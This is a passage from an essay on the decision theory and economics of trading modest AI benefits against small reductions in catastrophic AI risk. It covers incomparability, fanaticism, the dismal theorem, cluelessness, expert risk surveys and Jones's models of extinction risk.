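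Being permitted to choose either option can leave someone worse off after a series of choices. Chang describes a person who swaps hot tea for coffee, and then swaps the coffee for lukewarm tea. If the coffee is incomparable with both teas, each swap is permissible, but the person ends up with worse tea than they started with, which Chang calls a "merit pump".

A company that reconsiders its priorities every quarter could do the same. It starts with the 66-minute product, moves its engineers to the small cut in risk, and then moves them back to a product that saves only 60 minutes. Neither move was a mistake at the time, but the company ends up with a worse product than it started with at every exchange rate.

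One reply is that the reasons for choosing a project are also reasons to stick with it. Careers and most research projects succeed only if people stay with them. Broome points out that choosing law over music is also a decision against any less successful career in music. People may change their minds, but they should then disown the earlier decision. The change is puzzling only if they endorse both decisions at once. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a new reason to stay with it.

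Refusing every swap that isn't clearly an improvement can also go wrong. A comment on the forum post *Why Not Subagents* discusses a "myopic veto rule", which rejects any trade that looks worse by even one of several utility functions, without considering later trades. Suppose the company has the 60-minute product and could swap it for the small cut, then swap that for the 66-minute product. Under the veto rule, it would refuse the first swap and miss the improvement. The commenter notes that this is only one possible rule. A company that looks ahead, and never accepts anything worse than an option it has already given up, can avoid both this loss and the merit pump.

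### Hare's opaque sweetening

Caspar Hare found a harder problem, which arises in a single choice. Suppose a foundation offers the team a choice between two sets of funding terms. Under either, a fair coin decides which project the team carries out.

| Terms | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Product, 60 minutes each | Small cut |
| Improved | Small cut, made 10% larger | Product, 66 minutes each |

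Both sets of terms give each project a 50% chance, and the improved terms make each project slightly better. This seems a decisive reason to accept them. The general principle, called Stochastic Dominance, is to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes.

But however the coin lands, the improved terms will not give a better result than the plain terms. On heads, the choice is between a slightly larger cut and the product, and on tails it is between a slightly better product and the small cut. Neither pair can be ranked. A second principle, Statewise Maximality, conflicts with the first because it permits people not to prefer a gamble if they know that its outcome won't be preferable however things turn out.

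Hare would accept the improved terms. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) agree in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* and reply to the main opposing arguments.

One of those arguments is that people are always allowed to defer to what they would prefer if they knew everything. The team knows that it won't prefer the improved terms once the coin has landed, so it need not prefer them now. Francis and Gustafsson answer with two gambles on a fair coin that offer the same prize, except that one improves the prize on heads and the other on tails. People should be indifferent between the gambles before the toss, even though they know they would prefer one of them if they knew how the coin had landed. People therefore shouldn't always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information, and a defender of this argument has to explain why they may still defer to a lack of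 preference.

Another argument is that only final outcomes matter, and the improved terms are certain not to produce a preferable one. If the argument means ignoring every case where neither outcome is preferred, it leads to circular preferences. Suppose A+ is better than A, but neither can be ranked against B.

| Gamble | One-third chance | One-third chance | One-third chance |
|---|---|---|---|
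| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in the first column, and the other two columns can't be ranked. For the same reason, G2 is better than G3 in the second column and G3 is better than G1 in the third. Francis and Gustafsson propose looking instead at the considerations that make outcomes good. On average, the improved terms save more time and reduce risk more, so both considerations favour them.

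They also argue directly for the improved terms, starting with an apple, an orange and some poison. Nobody should care whether a fair coin gives them the apple on heads and the poison on tails, or the other way round. The same goes for the orange and the poison. Using standard principles of rational choice, they prove that anyone indifferent in both cases must also be indifferent about which fruit goes with which side of the coin, even someone who can't rank the two fruits. By the same reasoning, the team shouldn't care which project goes with which side. It can therefore swap the sides in the plain terms, and the improved terms are then better whether the coin lands heads or tails.

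The exchange-rate model gives the same answer, because the improved terms have a 10% higher expected value whatever a saved hour is worth. But accepting them means giving up Statewise Maximality, which many people find compelling. Starting from Hare's puzzle, *Hard Choices Made Harder* identifies several plausible constraints that no decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy together. Even so, if Stochastic Dominance is right, a team that can't rank two projects may still have to prefer one plan for pursuing them over another.

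### What a case for caution would have to add

"You can't put a price on a life" doesn't imply that preventing deaths comes first, though people often infer that it does. If lives and hours are incomparable, neither the product nor the small cut in risk is better than the other. A company that wants to build the product can appeal to incomparability as easily as one that wants to prevent a catastrophe. Singer's duty to prevent harm doesn't settle the choice, since it is convincing only where the sacrifice is clearly less important than the harm.

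Treating the values as harder to compare weakens the case for the risk project. If the admissible rates ran from 0.001 to 1,000, they would include rates above 350, and even the large cut would no longer be better than the product. Someone who accepted no limits on the rate could not say whether it was better to save people time or to avert 100,000 deaths in expectation.

The most direct way to support the small cut is to narrow the range of admissible rates. Few people would give up more than three and a half hours of life to avoid an hour of paperwork. If no reasonable person would, the small cut is better at every remaining rate, but then the two projects are comparable after all.

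Another possibility is a cautious rule for cases without a verdict, such as choosing the project with the better worst case across all admissible rates, but the result depends on the unit. Measured in years of life, the product could be worth as little as 1,140 and the small cut is always worth 40,000, so the rule favours the small cut. Measured in years of saved time, the small cut could be worth as little as 4,000 and the product is always worth 11,400, so the rule favours the product. Anyone who uses the rule to support caution has to explain why years of life are the right unit.

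A catastrophe is also permanent, whereas a team can usually build a delayed product later. This is a good reason to wait if the team might learn something by waiting, such as how dangerous the technology is or what its users would give up for a free hour. But if there is no fact about how the two values compare, research can't discover one, and what the team learns about the risk has to justify the delay.

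Duties can also guide a choice without a ranking. Elizabeth Anderson imagines someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She thinks ordinary moral thinking is about what the person owes their mother and their friend, and doesn't require comparing the overall value of the two. A developer whose own system creates the danger could similarly rely on the duty not to endanger others, but a team with a harmless product would need some other reason to prioritize a small reduction in catastrophic risk.

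## Very small probabilities of very large losses

One such reason could be the size of the stakes. If enough lives depend on avoiding a catastrophe, even a tiny reduction in its probability might be worth more than the saved hours. Critics often reply that this means chasing remote possibilities, but in the case of AI they conflate the probability of the catastrophe with the amount by which one project changes it.

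### How likely researchers think an AI catastrophe is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues and analysed the answers of 1,580. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

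The question covers more than extinction and sets no deadline. In December 2024, only about 10% of the people invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they publish less at those venues. Researchers also disagree widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%.

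Some prominent researchers give a similar figure for a much shorter period. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. But he added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

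Other figures concern much smaller disasters. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used the Delphi method, in which experts see the group's answers and can revise their own. The study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cost that much, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance that a billion people die.

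Estimates also depend on who is asked. When organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, have given estimates about a tenth as high as those of subject experts. Kauk also asked 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. He doubts that these are independent judgements because the models probably learned from published surveys. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence.

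Several critics dispute the reasoning behind the high estimates. One common argument for those estimates is that AI systems with almost any goal would find power useful and therefore seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. The argument leads to catastrophe only if systems would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, an older model, refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, but a sensible answer in conversation is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would act.

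Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that predictions of extinction are too vague to test, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, stresses how hard it would be to build a pathogen that could kill everyone. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. The Breakthrough Journal is sceptical of p(doom) figures but also criticises using extinction as the standard for AI safety. It notes that a RAND study ruled out extinction from nuclear war because there are too few warheads, though such a war could still kill billions.

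These figures are estimates, not measurements, but even if the median researcher's 10% is 100 times too high, the risk is still 1 in 1,000, several times an American's yearly risk of dying on the road. The catastrophe is a remote possibility only if the estimates are too high by a much larger factor.

### One project's share of the risk

One project can still have a tiny effect. Suppose the risk is 10% and 10,000 equally effective teams together lower it to 9%. Each team lowers the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, or 1 in a million, the same as the small cut in the worked example.

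People routinely take precautions against risks smaller than one in a million. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so wearing a seat belt on a ten-mile trip guards against a risk of roughly 1 in 8 million. People who buckle up can't consistently dismiss a one-in-a-million cut in catastrophic risk just because the probability is low. They might still object that expected value sets no minimum probability, so the same reasoning would apply to chances far below one in a million.

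### The devil's tickets

Dividing the probability by a million and multiplying the stakes by a million leaves the expected value unchanged:

| Reduction in probability | Deaths at stake | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10^15 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10^18 | 10^21 | 1,000 |

If each death takes away 40 years of life, the expected loss of life in every row outweighs the hours saved by 3.5 to 1. The probability in the last row is about the same as that of getting heads on 60 consecutive coin tosses. If value has no upper limit, a large enough prize can make up for any chance, however small, an implication called fanaticism.

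Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* shows how hard it is to avoid letting tiny probabilities of enormous values decide a choice. In its example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Next he offers 100 years, again cutting the remaining probability by a thousandth, and so on. Each exchange looks well worth making. After 50,000 of them, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

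There are three ways to respond. A reckless person accepts every exchange and ends up with almost no chance of any extra life. A timid person refuses one of them, and would have refused it however many years the devil had offered for that last thousandth. A third person approves of each exchange but still prefers the first ticket to the last, which means rejecting transitivity.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts recklessness in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can save someone from malaria or fund speculative physics that has a tiny chance of making an enormous number of happy lives possible. He agrees that funding the physics seems wrong, but argues that every theory that avoids this result has worse implications. Such a theory must either be extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability or change its ranking of two gambles when all their prizes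 are multiplied by the same factor.

His view is awkward in practice because any story about 10^30 lives outweighs both the product and the small cut in risk, unless the team gives the story a low enough probability. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well. But the case for the small cut doesn't depend on fanaticism, since it involves one billion people who already exist and a probability that people take seriously elsewhere.

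### Ignoring small chances or limiting value

Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below a threshold. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion and allows other people to choose differently. The 18th-century French naturalist Buffon had suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, because such a man doesn't worry about dying that day. A cut in catastrophic risk of 1 in a million is two billion times as large as Monton's threshold but only a hundredth of Buffon's.

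Nicholas Smith (not the Smith who proposed normic risk) argues that practical decisions require only limited precision, just as nobody has to cut a shelf to the nearest atom. In his view, every decision has a probability threshold below which people may ignore outcomes, though he doesn't give one number for all decisions.

Such thresholds have the same problems as de minimis rules within lexical rankings, and they make the value of a project jump at the cutoff. With a threshold of one in a million, a project that lowers the probability of a billion deaths by 1.01 in a million averts 1,010 deaths in expectation, but one that lowers it by 0.99 in a million counts for nothing, even if a trillion lives are at stake. This is a form of timidity. A threshold can also leave people indifferent to a free precaution that could only help, if its chance of helping is small enough.

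Another escape is to limit how bad an outcome can be. For example, let the badness of n deaths be

B(n) = n ÷ (1 + n/10 billion),

which rises with every death but never reaches 10 billion. The small cut then averts the equivalent of 909 deaths instead of 1,000, so it hardly changes. The one-in-a-trillion cut with 10^15 lives at stake falls from 1,000 to 0.01. A limit can therefore remove the fanatical cases without affecting choices about catastrophes on the scale of today's population.

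But outcomes near the limit have almost the same value. Under this formula, a 99.8% chance of losing 10^16 lives is better than losing 10^13 for certain. The first loss is a thousand times larger, but that difference matters less than the 0.2% chance of losing nobody.

It is also unclear which deaths count towards the limit. If the roughly 100 billion past deaths count, a death today is less than a hundredth as bad as it would have been at the start of history. Wilkinson objects to theories on which a choice can depend on facts about the distant past, such as how well life went in an ancient civilisation. Counting only the deaths at stake in the current decision avoids this problem, but then the value of a safety project can depend on whether a government approves it alone or together with others.

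### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These examples assume a catastrophe of known size. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman considered harms with no clear upper limit. His "dismal theorem" shows that the expected loss can then be infinite, even though the worst cases are extremely unlikely.

In a simple version, let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let welfare be −1/C, a standard formula in which losses hurt more the poorer people become. If C falls from 1 to 1/10, welfare falls from −1 to −10, and it has no lower limit as C approaches zero. If consumption falls tenfold k times, then C = 10^(−k) and the welfare loss is 10^k − 1.

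The expected loss is finite only if the probability falls fast enough as k rises. The probability falls extremely fast in a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, but it might fall only in proportion to 1/k⁴ in a thick-tailed one. The table gives each probability relative to the first row's, then multiplies it by the loss.

| Consumption falls to | Welfare loss | Relative probability, thick tail | Loss × probability, thick tail | Loss × probability, thin tail |
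|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1/16 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1/81 | 12 | 0.00001 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 1/256 | 39 | about 10^−11 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 999,999 | 1/1,296 | 772 | about 10^−29 |

The worst outcomes add almost nothing to the expected loss if the tail is thin, but if it is thick, their contributions eventually grow without limit, because 10^k outgrows any power of k, and the expected loss is infinite. In Weitzman's own version, the value of having a little more to consume in the future rises even faster, as 1/C², where C is future consumption. Society should therefore apparently give up almost everything today to be slightly better off in the worst case.

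Weitzman expected thick tails because people have limited data about the risks. Even if a harm follows a bell curve, they have to estimate the curve's width, and averaging over the possible widths gives a curve with a thick tail. To get a finite answer, he limited the loss to a value for civilisation as a whole, similar to the value economists put on a life, and the answer depends heavily on that limit.

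William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is thick enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second condition implausible because it implies that society should give up almost anything to remove an infinitesimal chance of ruin. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would happen only if governments failed to respond as the evidence accumulated. This is less reassuring for AI, since a takeover could leave little time to respond.

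The theorem doesn't apply to the worked example because the loss there can't exceed 40 billion life-years. Killing everyone alive would destroy about 320 billion life-years, which is also a finite loss. The theorem matters for extinction only if there is no limit to how bad extinction could be, and someone who believes that has already accepted the premise that leads to fanaticism.

### Choosing by the worst case

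A team might not trust any of these probabilities. Maximin doesn't use them, because it compares only the worst possible outcomes. Applied everywhere, it would keep people from crossing the street. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), recommends it only under certain conditions. He takes the first three from Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities.
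2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The alternatives have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The fourth condition keeps people from abandoning a useful project because of a far-fetched story.

A modest gain fits the second condition well, so Gardiner's principle could support refusing to launch a dangerous AI system that only saves people some paperwork. The principle fits Bostrom's version of the package deal much less well, because most people would care about gaining 1,400 years of life. It also doesn't support choosing the risk project in the worked example. The worst outcome is that the catastrophe happens anyway, whichever project the team chooses, so the projects tie under maximin.

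In *Maximin* (2020), Cass Sunstein calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general. But he thinks it can make sense when regulators can't assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic, unless avoiding that case would be very costly or mean giving up very large gains. He warns that new technologies may offer "miracles" as well as disasters, and that the chances of miracles are just as hard to estimate. Regulators using his version of the rule therefore still have to judge how much would be lost by being cautious.

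### When the probability is a range

Most teams know something about the odds, but not enough to justify a single number. They can use a range of probabilities and count one project as better only if it has the higher expected value across the whole range. Suppose the risk project lowers the probability of the catastrophe by between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. It is then worth between 4,000 and 400,000 life-years, while the product is worth 11,400, so neither project is better across the whole range.

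A range of exchange rates gave the same result. Here, though, the evidence is incomplete rather than the values, so more research on what the project would achieve could settle the choice.

Higher stakes don't necessarily settle the comparison. If a safety project might raise the probability of catastrophe by making AI systems more capable, the range of its estimated benefits would include negative values. Multiplying the number of lives at stake by a million would make both the best case and the worst case a million times larger, so it would still be unclear which option is better.

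In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the long-run effects of an act. In simple cluelessness, there is no more reason to expect these effects to be good than bad, so they seem to cancel out. Helping someone across the road may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and others to expect bad ones, and no obvious way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, may change the size of a population, which could help or harm later generations.

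Andreas Mogensen draws a more radical conclusion in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). If probabilities are imprecise and the long-run effects are large enough, altruistic donors may have no reason to prefer a charity that distributes bednets to one that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. There may likewise be no reason to prefer the risk project to the product, or the reverse, because saving 100 million hours also has unknown effects on the distant future.

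One objection to imprecise probabilities is that they can lead people to refuse a guaranteed gain. Adam Elga (2010) describes two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if an event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone whose probability for the event ranges from 10% to 90% may refuse each bet, even though accepting both guarantees a $5 profit. A defender of imprecise probabilities can answer that people should plan for both bets together, much as a company can avoid a merit pump by looking ahead.

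*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin and colleagues, develops a more recent response, which is to set aside the effects about which people are clueless. The team choosing between the two projects could ignore the effects on remote generations and compare what each project does for people alive now. This makes the choice manageable, but someone who believes that most of the value at stake lies in the far future would be basing the choice on a tiny fraction of that value.

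### Why a high risk can make a reduction less valuable

People who believe extinction is likely usually see this as a reason to spend more on preventing it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high risk can instead lower the value of reducing it, if the risk stays high over time.

His basic model gives each century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving the present century is then worth v for the century itself plus the expected value of all later ones, for a total of v/r. An action that lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore

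f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth the same whether the risk starts high or low, because two effects cancel out. Halving a 20% risk reduces the chance of extinction this century by more than halving a 2% risk does, but surviving the century is worth less because humanity is likely to die out soon afterwards. At 20% per century, the expected value of the future, v/r, is only five centuries' worth.

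Reducing the risk by an absolute amount a is worth a × v/r, so the same reduction is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises all the figures and widens the gap between them. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10% relative reduction is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20% and nearly 50,000v at 0.2%.

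Thorstad finds a similar effect in an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological extinction by 1%. In one of their models, this costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because another disaster is likely to cut short the future that the spending protects. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

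The argument depends on the assumption that risk will remain high. Many people who worry about extinction believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls to a very low level. With a 20% risk per century during that period, a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk has the following value:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
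|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The reduction in catastrophic risk is worth many centuries only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting both. Humanity may become wiser, but probably not enough to make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology could create risks faster than they can reduce them. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids but perhaps not against a hostile superintelligence.

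Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a system that can manage other risks. This may be the most important possibility for AI safety. If humanity must survive only one transition to superintelligence and is much safer afterwards, work on that transition could be extremely valuable even though the present risk is high. But Thorstad's basic model is closer to the truth if every later generation of AI systems brings a similar danger.

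His argument matters less when the comparison is with modest gains. Suppose the small cut lowers the probability of extinction this century, and the population stays at eight billion. A century then contains about 800 billion years of life. Even with a permanent 20% risk per century, the small cut is worth 800 billion × 1/1,000,000 ÷ 0.2, or 4 million life-years, about 350 times as much as the saved hours. If only people alive now count, and each has 40 years left, it is worth 320,000 life-years, or about 28 times as much. *High risk, low reward* allows that some safety work may be cheap enough to be worthwhile for its benefits to living people alone.

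## Economic models of AI gains and extinction risk

Economists who model the risk of extinction from AI assume that lives and convenience can be measured in a common unit, which people who find the two incomparable deny. They base the exchange rate on what people accept in return for small risks to their own lives. Someone who rejects every such rate can also reject the results. For everyone else, the models estimate how much risk a gain of a given size is worth, which a ranking of values doesn't settle.

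### How long to run a dangerous AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies a package deal. In the basic model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, but in each year it has a probability δ of killing everyone. A planner chooses the number of years, T. If consumption starts at c₀, then

consumption at the end: c = c₀ × e^(gT)

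probability of survival: e^(−δT).

For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume c forever. Jones gives death a value of zero, so the planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the gains and the losses equally, so they don't affect the choice.

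One more year of AI adds g × c to consumption. This is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit. The same year brings a probability δ of losing u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which means when

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the right side is 10. The planner should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

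How long the value of a year of life takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call risk aversion. With today's consumption set at 1, logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1) is u(c) = 6 + ln c, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is also 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

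With a risk aversion of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Well-being now has a ceiling of 7, and each doubling of consumption only halves the distance to it. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, after just 4.5 years. These results match the ones Jones reports:

| Risk aversion | Consumption at the end | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
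| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the level of risk aversion. Doubling one input changes the answer from 40 years to none, and Jones admits that both risk values are "completely made up". His 10% growth rate is also generous, at five times the long-run American rate. The one-in-three chance of extinction shows how the model behaves under logarithmic utility and is not an estimate of the risk society should accept.

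The model also implies that rich and poor people will disagree about whether to run the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. At a 2% annual risk of extinction, that person would run the AI for about 5.4 years, accepting a 10% total chance of extinction, while the average American would not run it at all.

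### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, adopting AI carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year. If risk aversion is 2, Jones finds that the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises this limit only to 7.1%. The limit stays low because well-being today is already 6 out of a possible 7, and ordinary growth would close part of the gap without AI.

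The limit rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The ceiling limits the value of extra consumption, but extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years extinction would take away. By Jones's formula, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI did not raise economic growth.

Caring more about the future can therefore raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting for AI's gains. In Jones's case of infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate reduces the maximum acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction then destroys more value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the maximum from 30% to 91%. In this version, births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever and the planner counts all the additional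 people. Jones also gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, where doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

He acknowledges that his models leave out safety research, and that it may be best to delay AI until such research has lowered the risk. In the models, a 10% chance of extinction is also as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and adopting their view would lower all of these limits.

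### The risk a modest gain can justify

Jones is interested in enormous gains, but his utility functions can also put a price on modest ones. The figures below are calculations from his formulas, not results that he reports. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption permanently by a fraction x, at a one-off risk p of extinction. The gain is worth the risk if

(1 − p) × u(1 + x) > u(1).

Both utility functions give today's consumption a value of 6. A 1% rise in consumption increases both values to about 6.01, so the largest acceptable risk is about 0.01/6.01, or 0.17%.

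| Permanent rise in consumption | Largest risk, logarithmic utility | Largest risk, risk aversion of 2 | Largest risk, lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 7.7% | 0 |
| To 55 times today's level | 40% | 14% | 0 |
| Without limit | Approaches 100% | 14.3% | 0 |

Risk aversion greatly changes how much risk a large gain justifies but has almost no effect for a small gain, because a short piece of any smooth utility curve is nearly straight. For a modest gain, the largest acceptable risk is the percentage gain divided by six, where six is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. People who disagree about modest gains are therefore disagreeing about that value. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead, a 1% gain would justify only half as much risk.

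A 0.17% risk is about 1 in 600, or about 13 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Accepting that risk to be 1% richer seems shocking, but it looks more ordinary from one person's point of view. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would gain $400 a year, or $16,000 over 40 years, which is 0.16% of the $10 million at which American agencies value a life.

However, as Shulman and Thornley explain, agencies usually estimate that value from risks of around 1 in 10,000. They ask people what they would pay to reduce such risks, or look at what people spend on bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Someone who would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,000 might want far more than $16,000 to accept a risk 16 times as large. Applying the same rate to everyone dying at once goes even further beyond the evidence.

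A permanent gain for everyone is also much bigger than the single hour that the product in the worked example saves each of its 100 million users. If people earn $40,000 for 2,000 hours of work, an hour is worth $20 and the product is worth $2 billion. A billion deaths at $10 million each come to $10 quadrillion, so the product could justify adding only about 2 in 10 million to the probability of that catastrophe, close to the 3 in 10 million from counting hours directly. Saving everyone an hour of work every week, forever, would be like a 2.5% raise and could justify a 0.4% risk of extinction.

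A finite exchange rate is often enough to rule out a risky launch, without resorting to lexical priority, which forbids all of these trades. If launching an AI system carried the 10% risk that the median AI researcher gives for AI in general, a 1% rise in consumption would fall short of justifying it by a factor of 60. To defend such a launch, a company would have to promise much larger gains or show that the risk is much lower.

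### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making that AI safer.

Jones starts with Covid-19, when Americans responded to a mortality risk of about 0.3% by limiting their economic activity so much that they lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high, so similar spending could be worthwhile. Jones gives this comparison little weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

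The value of life gives a more direct argument. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year. But no programme would remove the whole risk, so Jones models how far spending lowers it. In a form equivalent to his, if a country spends n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

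(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^n.

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger comes after ten years. In the model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

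Jones then runs 10 million simulations that draw the inputs from wide ranges, including a risk of 0% to 2% and a value of $5 million to $15 million per life. In 65% of them, the country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average recommendation is 8.1%. In 33%, it should spend nothing, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. These simulations give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the share that justify spending at least 1% to 84%.

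The numbers in this draft, from March 2025, don't seem to fit together. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 costs each person about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. It lowers their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to compare the effect of ten years' spending with the cost of one. If it counted the full cost, the baseline recommendation would be to spend nothing, since even the first dollar would bring back only about 40 cents. (The rougher calculation with $100,000 avoids this problem because it divides the sum by the number of years.)

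Spending 1% of GDP could still be right if safety work is more effective than Jones's baseline assumes. For the United States, 1% a year is about $2.8 trillion over a decade, or $8,500 per person. That spending would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a seventh of that money to lower each American's risk by at least 0.055 points. If they are roughly right, Jones's conclusion about 1% of GDP still holds, but it then depends on their estimate of what the money can achieve.

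### A cost-benefit case for present people

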